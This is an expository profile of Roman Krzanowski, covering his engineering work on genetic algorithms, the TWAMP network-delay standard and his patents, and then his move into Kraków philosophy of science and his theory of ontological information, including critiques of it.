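# Roman Krzanowski: from network engineering to the philosophy of information in Kraków

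## What did Krzanowski study and build as an engineer?

Roman M. Krzanowski is a telecommunications engineer who became a philosopher. He has a doctorate from the University of London and another, in philosophy, from the Pontifical University of John Paul II in Kraków, where he is an assistant professor. He worked as an engineer for Verizon, the American telephone company, mostly on measuring network performance. He has since developed a theory of "ontological information", in which information is a physical feature of the world that exists whether or not anyone knows of it. He also writes about robots and artificial intelligence.

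### Degrees

The fullest account of Krzanowski's education is his biographical entry (*Biogramy*) on the website of the Pontifical University of John Paul II. It credits him with graduate degrees in three fields, engineering, information science and philosophy, from Polish, British, Canadian and American universities. The Polish version lists computer science (*informatyka*) instead of information science. Neither version gives the country or year of any particular degree, so it is unclear whether he formally studied philosophy before his engineering career or only afterwards.

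Both the university and the publisher of his 2013 book credit Krzanowski with a PhD from the University of London. A speaker's note from Isocore, for a networking conference in 2005, lists a "Ph.D in AI applications" without naming a university. This is presumably the same degree, since the only other doctorate on record is the one in philosophy from Kraków. All three sources are short author notes, which people usually supply themselves, and none gives the college, the year or the title of the thesis. A catalogue of London theses would probably supply those details. "AI applications" fits the subject of the book he published in 2001, but the book is not evidence of what the thesis contained.

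### Genetic algorithms and radio towers

That book was about genetic algorithms, search methods that keep a population of candidate solutions and improve it by selection, recombination and random change. *Spatial Evolutionary Modeling* (Krzanowski and Raper, 2001) applied these methods to geographic information systems, the software that stores and analyses maps. Krzanowski edited the volume for Oxford University Press with Jonathan Raper, a specialist in such systems. They presumably wrote the first two of its seven chapters, since the contents list names nobody else for them. Other researchers wrote the remaining five, on problems such as where to put the names of rivers and cities on a map, or how to divide airspace to keep possible collisions few.

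Krzanowski and Raper wanted ideas about space, such as adjacency and containment, to shape the evolutionary algorithm itself, so that spatial evolutionary models would form a new branch of evolutionary algorithms. In *Spatial Evolutionary Modelling*, a 2004 review of their book for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, Wolf distinguishes this from simply giving map data to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and the book's argument depends on that distinction.

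Their main example is placing the towers of a wireless network so that as few as possible cover a given territory. This is an allocation problem, in which supply has to meet demand as efficiently as the constraints allow. *Fusion of spatial information systems and genetic algorithm for transmitter location* (2002), a paper on the same task, gives one reason for wanting a new method. The traditional design algorithms were slow and relied on simplified geometric models, and they represented real geography so badly that engineers had to correct the layouts by hand repeatedly.

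A small invented example, far simpler than anything in the book, shows how a genetic algorithm chooses tower sites. Ten villages, numbered 1 to 10, lie along a road from west to east. Six possible tower sites, A to F, also run from west to east. A tower at A would reach villages 1 to 3; at B, 3 and 4; at C, 4 to 7; at D, 6 and 7; at E, 7 and 8; and at F, 8 to 10.

The first step is to encode each layout as a string of six digits, one per site, with 1 for a tower and 0 for none. The string 110001 means towers at A, B and F. Programmers call such a string a chromosome, by analogy with biology.

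Next comes fitness, a score for each string. Let every village covered earn 3 points and every tower cost 2. With these weights a tower is worth building even if it adds only one village. The algorithm starts from a random population, here of four layouts:

| Chromosome | Towers | Villages covered | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110001 | A, B, F | 7 | 21 − 6 = 15 |
| 001110 | C, D, E | 5 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
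| 010010 | B, E | 4 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| 111111 | all six | 10 | 30 − 12 = 18 |

The algorithm then picks parents, favoring fitter layouts. Under one common rule, a layout's chance of being picked is proportional to its fitness. The scores add up to 50, so the first layout has a 30% chance at each draw, the second 18%, the third 16% and the last 36%. Weak layouts can still be picked because they may contain a useful piece. Suppose the first two, 110001 and 001110, are picked.

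Recombination cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the ends. If the cut falls after the third digit, one child starts with 001 from the second parent and ends with 001 from the first. The result, 001001, has towers only at C and F, which reach seven villages and score 21 − 4 = 17, better than either parent. The other child, 110110, also reaches seven villages but needs four towers, so it scores 13.

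The last step is mutation, which flips occasional digits at random. If it flips the first digit of 001001, the result is 101001, with towers at A, C and F. Those three cover all ten villages and score 30 − 6 = 24, the best possible score. If it flipped the last digit instead, the layout would lose its tower at F and its score would fall to 10. Most mutations don't help, and selection removes them over the following rounds. The algorithm repeats the cycle until the scores stop improving or time runs out.

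Six sites give only 64 layouts, few enough for anyone to check, but a hundred sites give more than 10^30, far too many to check them all. A genetic algorithm checks a tiny fraction of them and usually finds a good layout, though not necessarily the best one. It optimises only the fitness score, so if each tower took 4 points off the score instead of 2, the algorithm would leave a lone village without a signal.

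The invented case also shows roughly why the method suits geography. The digits run from west to east, so the cut after the third one joined the western half of one plan to the eastern half of another. Geographical problems often break down into local ones like this, and the publisher's description of Krzanowski and Raper lists this as one reason for using evolutionary algorithms on them.

Wolf liked the book overall. He found the first part a good introduction that dealt soundly with the difficulties programmers meet in practice, such as how to represent and score a solution. It also included a simple genetic algorithm in Java and a bibliography he found useful. He thought the book's main strength was bringing together concepts, methods and applications, and he accepted its central claim that established evolutionary methods can work in an explicitly spatial way.

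Wolf's complaints are mostly about the second part, on the towers. He wrote that it "appears cobbled together from several different pieces of research", with a voice that shifts between first and third person and some confusing figures. He wanted a glossary and a few more paragraphs on map algebra, a notation for calculating with map layers that the example relies on. His more interesting objection was that the book is "instrumentalist". It treats evolution as a tool for optimising things, when researchers were increasingly using evolutionary models to understand processes such as human decision-making. Wolf noticed hints at larger questions about learning and the discovery of knowledge, which the book did not pursue. That was a fair complaint for readers of a journal about simulating societies, but it is less fair to a book whose main example is a practical siting problem.

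### Measuring delay at Verizon

By 2005 Krzanowski was a "PMTS" at Verizon, which normally stands for principal member of technical staff. Isocore listed his main concerns as network performance, the interfaces between providers, and reliable network architectures. His latest work was on systems for monitoring services that Verizon sold, including private networks and phone calls over the internet. He was also writing drafts for the working group on performance metrics at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards.

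The best documented result of this work is RFC 5357, a standard from October 2008. *A Two-Way Active Measurement Protocol (TWAMP)* (Hedayat, Krzanowski and colleagues, 2008) specifies how two machines can measure the delay and loss between them. Its five authors came from Brix Networks, Verizon, AT&T Labs, Juniper Networks and Nortel Networks. Krzanowski is listed second, but the document does not describe each author's contribution, so his share in the design is unknown. The IETF made the protocol a Proposed Standard and has since updated it.

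Engineers could already measure network delay with ping. One machine sends a packet, the other echoes it, and the first machine times the gap. But the second machine may take a while to reply, and ping counts that time as network delay. The IETF also had an earlier protocol, OWAMP, for measuring delay in one direction, but its accuracy depends on how closely the clocks at the two ends agree.

TWAMP keeps the round trip and subtracts the wait at the far end. The measuring machine first opens a control connection, over which the two sides agree on a security mode and set up a test. It then acts as the session-sender and the far machine as the session-reflector. For every test packet that arrives, the reflector sends one back as quickly as it can. Each exchange produces four times:

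- T1, when the packet leaves the sender, by the sender's clock
- T2, when it reaches the reflector, by the reflector's clock
- T3, when the reply leaves the reflector, by the reflector's clock
- T4, when the reply reaches the sender, by the sender's clock

The reply carries the first three, and the sender notes the fourth itself. The whole exchange took T4 − T1, of which T3 − T2 was time inside the reflector. The round-trip delay of the network is what remains:

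(T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

Suppose a packet takes 20 milliseconds to reach the reflector, waits there for 5 and takes 30 to return. In the right-hand column below, the reflector's clock is 100 milliseconds ahead of the sender's.

| Milliseconds | Clocks agree | Reflector's clock 100 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | 20 | 120 |
| T3 | 25 | 125 |
| T4 | 55 | 55 |
| T4 − T1 | 55 | 55 |
| T3 − T2 | 5 | 5 |
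| Round-trip delay | 50 | 50 |

The answer is the same because the formula never subtracts a time on one clock from a time on the other. The error of 100 milliseconds is in both T2 and T3, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Calculating each direction separately from the same figures would give 120 milliseconds for the way out and an impossible minus 70 for the way back, although the two still add up to 50. Unsynchronized clocks are therefore enough to measure the round trip, but not to tell whether the outward or the return path is slow.

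The cancellation is exact only for a constant error. A clock that runs at the wrong speed leaves a small error. For example, if the reflector's clock gains one part in ten thousand, the error over a 5-millisecond wait is half a microsecond.

Packet numbers show in which direction a packet was lost. The reflector copies the sender's number for each packet into the reply and adds a running number of its own. Suppose the sender transmits ten packets, numbered 0 to 9, and gets no reply to 3 and 7. If the reflector's own numbers have no gap where packet 3 should be, the packet was lost on the way out. If they skip a number where 7 should be, the reflector did reply and the reply was lost on the way back. Hedayat and colleagues also describe a simpler version, TWAMP Light, in which the reflector need not keep track of the session. Such a reflector just copies the sender's number into both places,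 so the two kinds of loss can't be told apart.

The security modes involve a similar practical trade-off between protection and accurate timing. In the fully encrypted mode, the reflector must read its clock before encrypting the packet, so the encryption time falls after T3 and counts as network delay. The authenticated mode encrypts only the first block of the packet, which contains the sequence number, and sends the timestamps unencrypted. The reflector can therefore read its clock at the last moment and record a more accurate time.

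### How many patents?

The Pontifical University of John Paul II describes Krzanowski as "holding 30+ patents". Two words in that phrase need care, "holding" and "patents".

The patent *Systems and Methods for Measuring Network Performance* (Krzanowski and Hedayat, 2014) lists Krzanowski and Keynam Hedayat, who is also the first author of the TWAMP standard, as inventors on its front page. The assignee, or owner, is a company in Ashburn, Virginia, whose name is garbled in the scanned text as "Ystron Services Corp." but is almost certainly Verizon. On this evidence, Krzanowski is an inventor on patents that his employer holds.

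Patent Leaderboard's *Roman Krzanowski*, a listing of US patents by inventor, shows six granted in 2011. They include one on measuring network performance, again with Hedayat, and one on monitoring "pseudowires" (emulated dedicated lines), with no co-inventor listed. The listing shows three more for 2016, on signalling faults in Ethernet networks, choosing routes and distributing content. These and the June 2014 patent add up to ten.

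GoodIP's *Krzanowski Roman*, another commercial database, gives 14 as his "Total Patents" and lists twelve of them. Eleven of the twelve have publication numbers ending in A1, the code for a published application, which the patent office may still refuse. The other, on synchronising network tests, has the code B1 for a grant and raises the count from ten to eleven. Three of the applications have the same titles as patents already counted, so adding GoodIP's 14 to the earlier ten would be a mistake. The remaining eight may or may not have been granted; if all were, the total would be nineteen.

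Krzanowski is named as an inventor on at least eleven granted US patents. Only the university's biography gives the figure of more than thirty. That figure could be right, since the yearly lists cover only 2011 and 2016 and he may have counted applications. Author notes are also unreliable on such numbers. The one with his 2013 book credits him with "the US Patent for network performance monitoring", although he had at least six US patents by then.

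### The 2013 book and the end of the Verizon years

Krzanowski's *Metro Ethernet Services for LTE Backhaul* (2013) is a 208-page book for engineers who design mobile networks. Phones connect by radio to a nearby base station, and backhaul connects the base station to the operator's core network. The book explains how to build backhaul for LTE, the fourth generation of mobile technology, using carrier Ethernet, a version of ordinary office networking technology that operators sell as a service across a city. It covers the separate standards and components, how they depend on one another, and the trade-offs between them. Two chapters cover quality of service and one covers "SOAM", the tools operators use to monitor a service and find its faults, so the book's subject is close to that of his patents.

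It is uncertain when Krzanowski joined Verizon, and the date he left is not on record. According to the author note for the 2013 book, he had worked in telecommunications for over 15 years, so he entered the industry no later than about 1998, but the note does not mention Verizon. The TWAMP standard of October 2008 is the last document that firmly places him there. The patents granted in 2016 appear under Verizon's name, but they do not establish that he still worked there that year, because a grant can come years after the invention and the heading seems to follow the owner of the patent. Patent Leaderboard's *Keynam Hedayat* also lists Hedayat as an inventor at Verizon, although he worked for Brix Networks in 2008. Two of the patents granted in 2016 go back to applications published in 2013. The US office normally publishes applications about eighteen months after filing, so Krzanowski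 was probably still inventing things for Verizon in about 2011.

There is even less evidence for a reported adjunct post at Polytechnic University in Brooklyn. The "About the Author" section of Barnes & Noble's page for Krzanowski and Raper's book has just two lines, "Polytechnic University" and "City University of London". The order suggests that the first is Krzanowski's affiliation. The page gives no rank, date or city, and neither the university in Kraków nor Isocore mentions such a post. He may well have taught there, but no first-hand source for it has turned up.

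## How did he enter the Kraków philosophical circle?

Krzanowski's first known appearance among the Kraków philosophers was in June 2016, three years after his book on backhaul. The only sign of philosophy in between is *Studying with Grand Master*, a 2014 book on taekwondo that the Pontifical University of John Paul II describes as phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. When he joined the circle, it was nearly forty years old and had its own journal, a research centre and an established approach to philosophy.

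### Heller's circle

The circle goes back to Karol Wojtyła, the future Pope John Paul II, who brought scientists and philosophers together for discussions when he was a bishop in Kraków. Feder's *Polish cosmologist wins religion prize* dates the group to the 1960s, while Polak and Trombik's *The Kraków School of Philosophy in Science* (2022) dates the first meetings to the 1970s. The meetings grew into regular seminars under Michał Heller, a priest, cosmologist and philosopher, and his younger colleague Józef Życiński.

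In the late 1970s Heller and Życiński founded the Center for Interdisciplinary Studies at the Pontifical Academy of Theology, which later became the Pontifical University. Trombik's *The origin and development of the Center for Interdisciplinary Studies* describes it as an informal institution. The Center's journal, *Zagadnienia Filozoficzne w Nauce* (*Philosophical Problems in Science*, ZFN), first appeared in 1978.

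The Copernicus Center for Interdisciplinary Studies opened in 2008. Kwiatek (2012), in *The history of The Copernicus Center for Interdisciplinary Studies*, traces it to the older centre's three decades of work. Heller gave the new centre his entire Templeton Prize of 1.6 million dollars. It began as a joint unit of the Pontifical University and the Jagiellonian University, according to Polish Science's *Rev. Prof. Michał Heller becomes the laureate of the Erazm and Anna Jerzmanowski Award*.

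The journal ZFN has its office in the Pontifical University's philosophy faculty, Copernicus Center Press publishes it, and Heller is its honorary editor. A philosopher can therefore teach at the university and write for the journal without belonging to the Copernicus Center.

### What philosophy in science asks of a philosopher

The circle's shared approach is "philosophy in science", which looks for philosophical problems within scientific work. Heller set it out in a 1986 essay, which ZFN reprinted in English as *How is philosophy in science possible?* (2019). His opponents were Catholic philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas. They held that philosophy and the empirical sciences lie on separate planes, with different methods and mutually untranslatable languages. Heller was tempted to attribute this view to a wish to protect philosophy from conflict with science and to excuse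 philosophers who didn't know any science.

Heller described three kinds of problem for philosophers to work on: the influence of philosophical ideas on scientific theories; old questions, such as the nature of time, that have become entangled with physics; and assumptions scientists make without argument, for example that mathematics can describe nature. Working on these problems requires close knowledge of some science. In a later passage, which Polak (2019) quotes in *Philosophy in science*, Heller gave two ways to gain it: practise a science, or study its history. He thought history might work better, because it isn't limited to one person's perspective and the philosopher can learn from the best scientists.

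Heller's main example is Isaac Newton, who believed in both absolute time and absolute space. He thought that time flows evenly whatever happens in it and that space stays fixed whatever moves through it. Newton meant to build both ideas into his mechanics, and generations of physicists thought he had, but Heller argued that Newton had succeeded only with time.

Suppose a passenger on a train moving at 20 metres per second taps the table, waits ten seconds and taps the same spot again. For the passenger, both taps happened in the same place, but for someone on the platform they happened 200 metres apart. Newton's laws work equally well for both observers, so mechanics can't determine which of them is really at rest, and "the same place at a later time" has no absolute meaning. But both agree that ten seconds passed. The theory's structure therefore includes absolute time but not absolute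 space, although Newton believed in both.

Many methodologists would object that Newton's philosophy explains only how he found his theory and has no bearing on whether it is correct. Heller replied that anyone can check mathematically whether a theory contains absolute time, and that the answer doesn't depend on what its author believed. This works well for mechanics, but it is harder to see how to run the same check on a subject without such exact mathematics, and Krzanowski's subject, information, is a much less settled notion than Newton's time and space.

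### From a workshop talk to a university post

Krzanowski gave the June 2016 talk, "Informacja jako struktura" ("Information as structure"), at the tenth Workshop on the Philosophy of Nature, held in Kraków from 16 to 19 June. The evidence for the talk is his own reference list in Krzanowski (2016), *Towards a Formal Ontology of Information. Selected Ideas of K. Turek*, his earliest known article in ZFN. The list also shows that he was consulting web sources for the article in 2015, so he was interested in the subject at least a year before the talk.

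The article fitted the journal closely. It discusses Krzysztof Turek's account of information as a part of nature, and Turek had published on the subject in the first issue of Zagadnienia Filozoficzne w Nauce. In the journal's contents page (2016), Krzanowski's article comes directly after one by Heller on Leibniz and Newton.

The date of his university appointment is not on record, but he was using the university as his affiliation by 29 March 2022, when it announced a workshop with him as one of the contacts. The university gives his rank as "adiunkt", or assistant professor. The 2023 *Contributors*, a set of author notes in the Kraków philosophy journal *Argument*, lists him as an associate professor in English but as "dr, adiunkt" in Polish. "Associate professor" is probably a loose translation, because associate professors in Poland normally have a habilitation, a further qualification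 after the doctorate, and neither version mentions one for him.

Meanwhile he had become a regular contributor to ZFN. According to the university's list of his publications, he wrote for every issue from number 68 (2020) to number 73 (2022), and his contributions included several book reviews. He was also guest editor of number 73, with Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The masthead of Philosophical Problems in Science (2022) lists the two separately from the four-person editorial board. His editorial note introduces eight papers, two essays and three book reviews on computing and information, some of them from a conference in December 2021.

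Two of those pieces are about Krzanowski's own work. Łukasz Mścisławski, a philosopher at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, assesses his concept of information. In *Beyond epistemic concepts of information*, Paweł Polak, the journal's editor-in-chief, reviews Krzanowski's book on the concept and presents the theory as a case of philosophy in science. Krzanowski and Polak wrote a third piece together. Krzanowski's note describes Mścisławski's paper as a critical evaluation, so the journal issue was open to disagreement. Still, both assessments appeared in an issue Krzanowski edited, and one is by his co-author, so they are weak evidence of how philosophers elsewhere received the theory.

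Krzanowski's ties to the Copernicus Center are indirect. Its press publishes ZFN, and Polak lists himself in *Paweł Polak : Curriculum Vitae* as a member since 2008 and as head of its research group on "Philosophy in information science" since 2012. Polak also signed *Current perspectives on the development of the philosophy of informatics* (Polak, 2017) as affiliated with both the university and the Center. Krzanowski gives only the university in the special issue and in the contributor notes, and no source found calls him a member of the Center. Heller and a colleague once used "Kraków school" for everyone in the Center's milieu, a label that Polak and Trombik consider very imprecise. The label might cover Krzanowski, but it would not make him a member of the Center.

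### Reading Heller on information

Krzanowski wrote about the founder, Heller, in *From philosophy in science to information in nature* (Krzanowski, 2023), part of which comes from his own doctoral thesis. Heller never wrote a theory of information. Krzanowski collected sixteen short passages from Heller's books and articles, translated them, and compared them to the surviving fragments of the earliest Greek philosophers.

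Heller's main idea was that information increases as the number of possibilities falls. Three letters chosen freely from the English alphabet can form 17,576 strings. If they must spell "cat", only one is possible, and on Heller's account the restricted set contains more information than the free one. A law of physics restricts nature in the same way, for instance by ruling out a ball that bounces higher each time with nothing pushing it. Heller concluded that each law is information, and that scientists decode the information in the structure of the world.

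Krzanowski admires this but finds much of it unclear, including whether the laws of nature are information or only express it, and whether a structure encodes information or is information. He finds no answer in Heller and promises to report only what Heller said, not what he might have meant. He doesn't quite keep that promise. Heller says in one passage that if the world contains anything beyond form, physics cannot detect it, but Krzanowski later credits him with the much bolder claim that information may itself be "something beyond the form".

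He also argues that Heller's ideas agree with the mathematician Mark Burgin's general theory of information, and that each lends the other some legitimacy. Such agreement would be some evidence for their ideas, since Heller, a cosmologist, and Burgin worked by different methods. But Heller did not draw the connection himself, and Krzanowski says the relevant passages are ambiguous, so they could agree with several theories.

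### Polak and philosophy in technology

Polak, Krzanowski's closest collaborator in Kraków, also began in telecommunications. He earned a master's degree in the field in 2001 at what is now AGH University of Krakow, then moved to philosophy, completing a doctorate in 2004 and a habilitation in 2013. He became an editor of ZFN in 2005 and its editor-in-chief in 2015, the year before Krzanowski's first article there. Since 2018 he has held a chair in the history and philosophy of science. No source describes how the two met. Their earliest joint papers on the university's list date from 2020 and are about ethics for robots.

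Their shared programme is "philosophy in technology", which looks for the philosophical assumptions inside engineering. They presented it at an online workshop on 31 May 2022, organised with Paweł Stacewicz of the Warsaw University of Technology. In the call for papers, *Workshop Philosophy in Technology 31st of May, 2022* (Pontifical University of John Paul II, 2022), the organisers wrote that the key was "in", not "of". They claimed that the best engineers are usually philosophers, knowingly or not, but also invited speakers who disagreed with the idea. The Polish version of the call adds a religious side, quoting Pope Francis and describing the organisers as Catholic scholars who want to accompany the development of technology by thinking critically about it.

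The programme of the *Workshop Philosophy in Technology* (2022) included talks on Husserl, computer games, the foundations of AI and whether a robot could be a capitalist in Marx's sense. A second workshop followed in Wrocław in April 2023. Both men are again on the organising committee for *Philosophy in Technology*, another workshop in the series.

Polak and Krzanowski have each published a statement of the programme, and the two abstracts share several sentences. In *Philosophy in technology* (2023), Polak says that the article extends his part of a joint conference paper and that he and Krzanowski formulated the conclusions together. He credits Krzanowski as the "true spiritus movens", or driving spirit, of the conference series. Krzanowski is the sole author of the other statement, *Philosophy in Technology* (2024), which he traces to a paper presented at the April 2023 workshop. He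 thanks Polak for discussions and ideas. Polak's version has a section on theology, while Krzanowski's instead has six sample problems, all about computing and AI.

Polak and Krzanowski both start from Heller. Polak describes philosophers of technology as looking at technology from outside and asking what it is or how it affects society. He and Krzanowski want instead to reconstruct the philosophy built into a particular device or method. They treat what its makers say they believe as secondary to what the technology does. Heller had taken the same approach when he separated Newton's beliefs from the structure of Newtonian mechanics.

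The practical aim is to make engineers aware of such assumptions and to remove those that hold back their work. *Preparing for the Philosophical Challenges of Digital Technoscience* (Polak, 2024) compares a valve amplifier with a social robot. The amplifier's designer works with quantities that can go on a specification sheet, such as distortion, output power, weight and cost. The robot's designer also has to decide what counts as a social attitude, whether it can be measured, and which ethical system the robot should follow. Even engineers who never consider these questions settle them through their design choices.

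Polak describes the method in four parts: find classical philosophical questions in technology, adapt old concepts to technical use, expose hidden assumptions, and work out their consequences. Much of this work concerns what words mean. An engineer may call a vacuum cleaner autonomous because it runs without supervision, but a philosopher who follows Kant uses "autonomy" to mean acting on principles one has given oneself. Polak and Krzanowski call such a difference a "semantic gap" and blame it for both exaggerated and neglected fears about technology.

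Whole brain emulation, one of Krzanowski's six problems, illustrates the method. The goal is to reproduce a brain in a computer so that it functions just like the original mind. Krzanowski counts eight assumptions behind this goal and discusses three. The brain's relevant functions must be computable, meaning that a step-by-step procedure could perform them. A real computer must be able to run the simulated parts. The emulation must also not need all the functions of a body.

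Hunger depends partly on hormones from the gut, and fear partly on adrenaline from glands above the kidneys. Engineers could leave such signals out, imitate them crudely or simulate the organs as well. Their choice depends on what they think a mind is, and a better scanner won't help them decide. Krzanowski concludes that nobody can judge the project before examining its model of the mind, and he admits that philosophers don't have the answer yet either.

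He is right that the assumptions come first, but calling them "philosophical rather than technical" oversimplifies. How much a mind depends on gut hormones is partly a question for experiments, and he includes neurology among the fields that might settle it. Philosophers can usefully point out that a choice is being made, but that is a smaller contribution than the programme sometimes promises.

Polak acknowledges that parts of the approach already exist in the philosophy of technology, and that other writers had used similar ideas and even a similar name by 2007. His claim in the same article that AI "has stalled" because of failed philosophical ideas was wrong when he published it in 2024. Large language models were improving quickly, and their developers had not first settled what thinking is. Older, rule-based AI supports the programme better. It assumed that intelligence consists of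 applying explicit rules to symbols. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that assumption decades before most engineers abandoned it, though they abandoned it mainly because systems that learn from data worked better.

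## What does he mean by ontological information?

In Krzanowski's theory, ontological information is what gives physical things their organisation. He contrasts it with epistemic information, which is information in the everyday sense of meaning, knowledge or a message. Epistemic information depends on someone or something that interprets it. The two terms come from the philosopher John Searle's distinction between what is known and what exists.

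Krzanowski developed the idea in articles from 2016 onwards and then in a doctoral thesis at the Pontifical University, *Ontological Information. Investigation into the Properties of Ontological Information*, which he dates to 2021. The sources found do not name the supervisor or reviewers, or give the defence date. World Scientific published his book *Ontological Information: Information in the Physical World* in 2022.

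### Three properties and a teacup

The most compact statement of the theory is a conference paper with almost the same title as the book. Krzanowski and Polak (2022), in *Ontological Information*, give such information three properties:

- **Epistemic neutrality.** Information has no meaning in itself. An agent may derive a meaning from it, and different agents may derive different meanings or none.
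- **Physical embodiment.** Information is a physical phenomenon, subject to physical laws, and whatever exists physically contains it.
- **Formative nature.** Information is responsible for the organisation of the physical world. Structures and forms express it, but it is not itself structure.

They add two corollaries, which they consider less fundamental and more open to dispute. The first is that information can be quantified, and the second is that changes in the organisation of physical objects count as computation, or information processing.

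Their example is a teacup. Its shape is not information, they write, but "information is being expressed in the shape of a teacup". To a thirsty person, the hollow and the handle mean something to drink from, while to an ant, the curved wall of the same cup means a climb to some sugar. They derive different meanings from the same organisation. If both went away, those meanings would be gone, but the cup would still be hollow and have a handle. An agent can also be a machine, such as a robot that loads dishwashers, as long as it can sense the organisation.

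The corollaries are harder to apply to the cup. A scanner that records points a millimetre apart produces far fewer bits than one that records them a tenth of a millimetre apart, so the quantity of information depends partly on the scanner. If the cup breaks, its organisation changes, so the breakage counts as a computation, and by that standard so does almost everything that happens. Krzanowski listed this problem among his open questions in the 2020 article *What Is Physical Information?*, and in 2025 he was still asking whether using the term so broadly would trivialise the idea of computing.

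### From Turek's forms to a theory of his own

Krzanowski took the idea that information belongs to nature largely from two papers that Turek published in 1978 and 1981. Turek borrowed Aristotle's view that things are composites of form and matter. In a collection of identical balls, form makes each one a ball and matter makes them separate balls. Neither form nor matter can exist without the other. Turek defined information as a finite structure that forms one thing and could also form another. The pattern of holes in a punched card qualifies, because a second card could have the same pattern.

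Krzanowski (2016), in *Towards a Formal Ontology of Information*, thought these ideas deserved to be better known but objected that they don't suit snowflakes. Conditions in the air shape each snowflake as it grows, so the water doesn't seem to take on a ready-made form. He suggested that form might be a process instead of a fixed template. This is a good objection to the picture of the balls. It is a weaker objection to Turek's definition, which requires only that a second thing *could* have the same structure, because even a unique snowflake meets that condition.

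For Turek, information is a kind of structure. Krzanowski (2017) gave up that view in *Minimal Information Structural Realism*. He claimed that information is objective and that we perceive it as structure, but that it is not identical to the structures we perceive. The title refers to structural realism, the view that science reveals the structure of nature, on the grounds that structure survives when one theory replaces another.

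One of his two arguments for this comes from Heller. Physicists have three mathematically different ways of describing how a quantum system changes, named after Schrödinger, Heisenberg and Dirac, and all three give the same predictions. Heller concluded that they must refer to something invariant behind the mathematics, and Krzanowski proposed to think of it as information. Heller's inference is reasonable, but Krzanowski's proposal adds little more than a name for the invariant. He claimed only that his reading was consistent with physics, but the simpler reading that the invariant is a structure is also consistent with physics.

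### Why information can't be only knowledge

His other argument was that every definition of information as knowledge relies on something that isn't knowledge. Krzanowski (2020), in *Why can information not be defined as being purely epistemic?*, gives the longer version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Epistemic information exists only when an agent interprets something.
2. The agent needs something to interpret, usually a physical stimulus.
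3. Definitions of epistemic information therefore bring in a physical basis, under names such as "data" or "signals", without accounting for it.
4. Scientists in several fields describe the organisation of nature itself as information, with no agent involved.
5. A purely epistemic concept of information is therefore incomplete.

His main example for the third step is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who defines information as well-formed, meaningful data. Floridi builds it from units called infons, and Krzanowski objects that these are partly like physical particles and partly like items of meaning.

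He also insists that ontological information isn't enough by itself, because it has no meaning and so can't account for knowledge. An agent produces epistemic information by comprehending ontological information, and the result has features that the ontological information lacked. Epistemic information can also shape ontological information, as when a potter turns an idea of a cup into a cup. Krzanowski concludes that a full account needs both concepts and that neither reduces to the other.

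The first two steps are hard to deny, but they establish only that interpretation needs a physical world, not that the thing interpreted is already information. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, about how scientists use the word "information".

The evidence for that step is uneven. Krzanowski quotes four writers in support of the ontological view. Tom Stonier wrote that any organised physical system contains information, and César Hidalgo that the universe consists of energy, matter and information. But the mathematician Keith Devlin says only "perhaps", and the physicist Sean Carroll calls words like "information" "a useful way of talking" about certain events, though he adds that their usefulness reflects something true about the world.

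In the book he pieced such remarks together into a theory, as he also did with Heller's passages. As Polak describes it, Krzanowski first draws eight intuitions from scientists' scattered comments. He then summarises the existing philosophical accounts, including those of Turek, Heller and Stonier, in eleven claims, and finally reduces all of these to the three properties and two corollaries. This is a sensible way to find what writers have in common, but he chose writers who already treated information as part of nature, so their agreement on that point is not much evidence that they are right.

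The best-known rival is Claude Shannon's measure from 1948. For a source that sends messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four equally likely messages give 2 bits. If their probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the figure falls to 1.75 bits because the receiver can guess better. What the messages mean and what they are made of do not affect the result. Krzanowski considers the measure extremely useful for engineering, but he does not think it explains what information is.

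Krzanowski never fully settles whether Shannon's measure concerns epistemic or ontological information. In the 2020 article he classes it as epistemic because it concerns messages between a sender and a receiver. Yet the measure ignores meaning, which is the usual mark of epistemic information. In the same article he writes that quantified models describe forms and structures, which would make them measures of ontological information, and his first corollary depends on this second reading.

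### The disagreement with Rovelli

The physicist Carlo Rovelli also starts from information without a mind, but he tries to get meaning out of it. Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, begins with correlation. Two systems have information about each other if they can be in fewer joint states than their separate states would allow:

S = log₂(N_A × N_B) − log₂ N_AB

Two lamps that can each be on or off have four possible combinations. If one switch controls both, only two remain, so S is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Meaning then comes from evolution. If a correlation between a bacterium's internal state and a nearby poison helps the bacterium escape, the correlation is meaningful for it. Rovelli does not claim that this covers everything people mean by "meaning".

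Krzanowski responded in April 2020 with a short comment, *Does purely physical information have meaning?*, and later returned to the subject. His main objection is that meaning belongs to conscious agents, so finding it in bacteria projects human qualities onto nature. He also objects that Rovelli's formula compares real states with merely possible ones, and that Shannon's theory brings in a sender and a receiver.

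The last two objections are weak. Physicists count possible states whenever they calculate an entropy, and the formula treats the two lamps alike, so neither is the sender. The first is partly a dispute about a word. Krzanowski and Polak allow any organic or artificial system that senses information to derive meaning from it, and a bacterium seems to qualify. The real difference is that Rovelli's information is a relation between two systems, while Krzanowski holds that a single object contains information whether or not it is correlated with anything. No reply from Rovelli has turned up. He gave the same physical account of meaning in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024).

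### Mścisławski's criticism and Polak's review

Mścisławski (2022) gives the most detailed criticism of the theory in *Is information ontological or physical, or is it perhaps something else?* He finds the project promising and presents most of his points as subjects for further research, but some of them are serious.

The most important question is how information relates to matter. If it is inherent in matter, Mścisławski argues, the theory doesn't explain why matter takes the forms it does. If it is something else that "stands behind" physical structures, it seems to have no physical character of its own. He prefers the second option and would call such information metaphysical. Information would then still give matter its form, but it would no longer be physically embodied.

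The laws of physics present a similar difficulty. If they are only human descriptions of regularities, they are epistemic and there is little conflict. But some philosophers think the laws are mathematical structures that exist independently and govern matter. In that case the laws already organise matter, and it is unclear what role remains for information. If mathematics determined the physical world completely, information would also be tied to particular mathematical structures, although Krzanowski denies that information is itself a mathematical structure.

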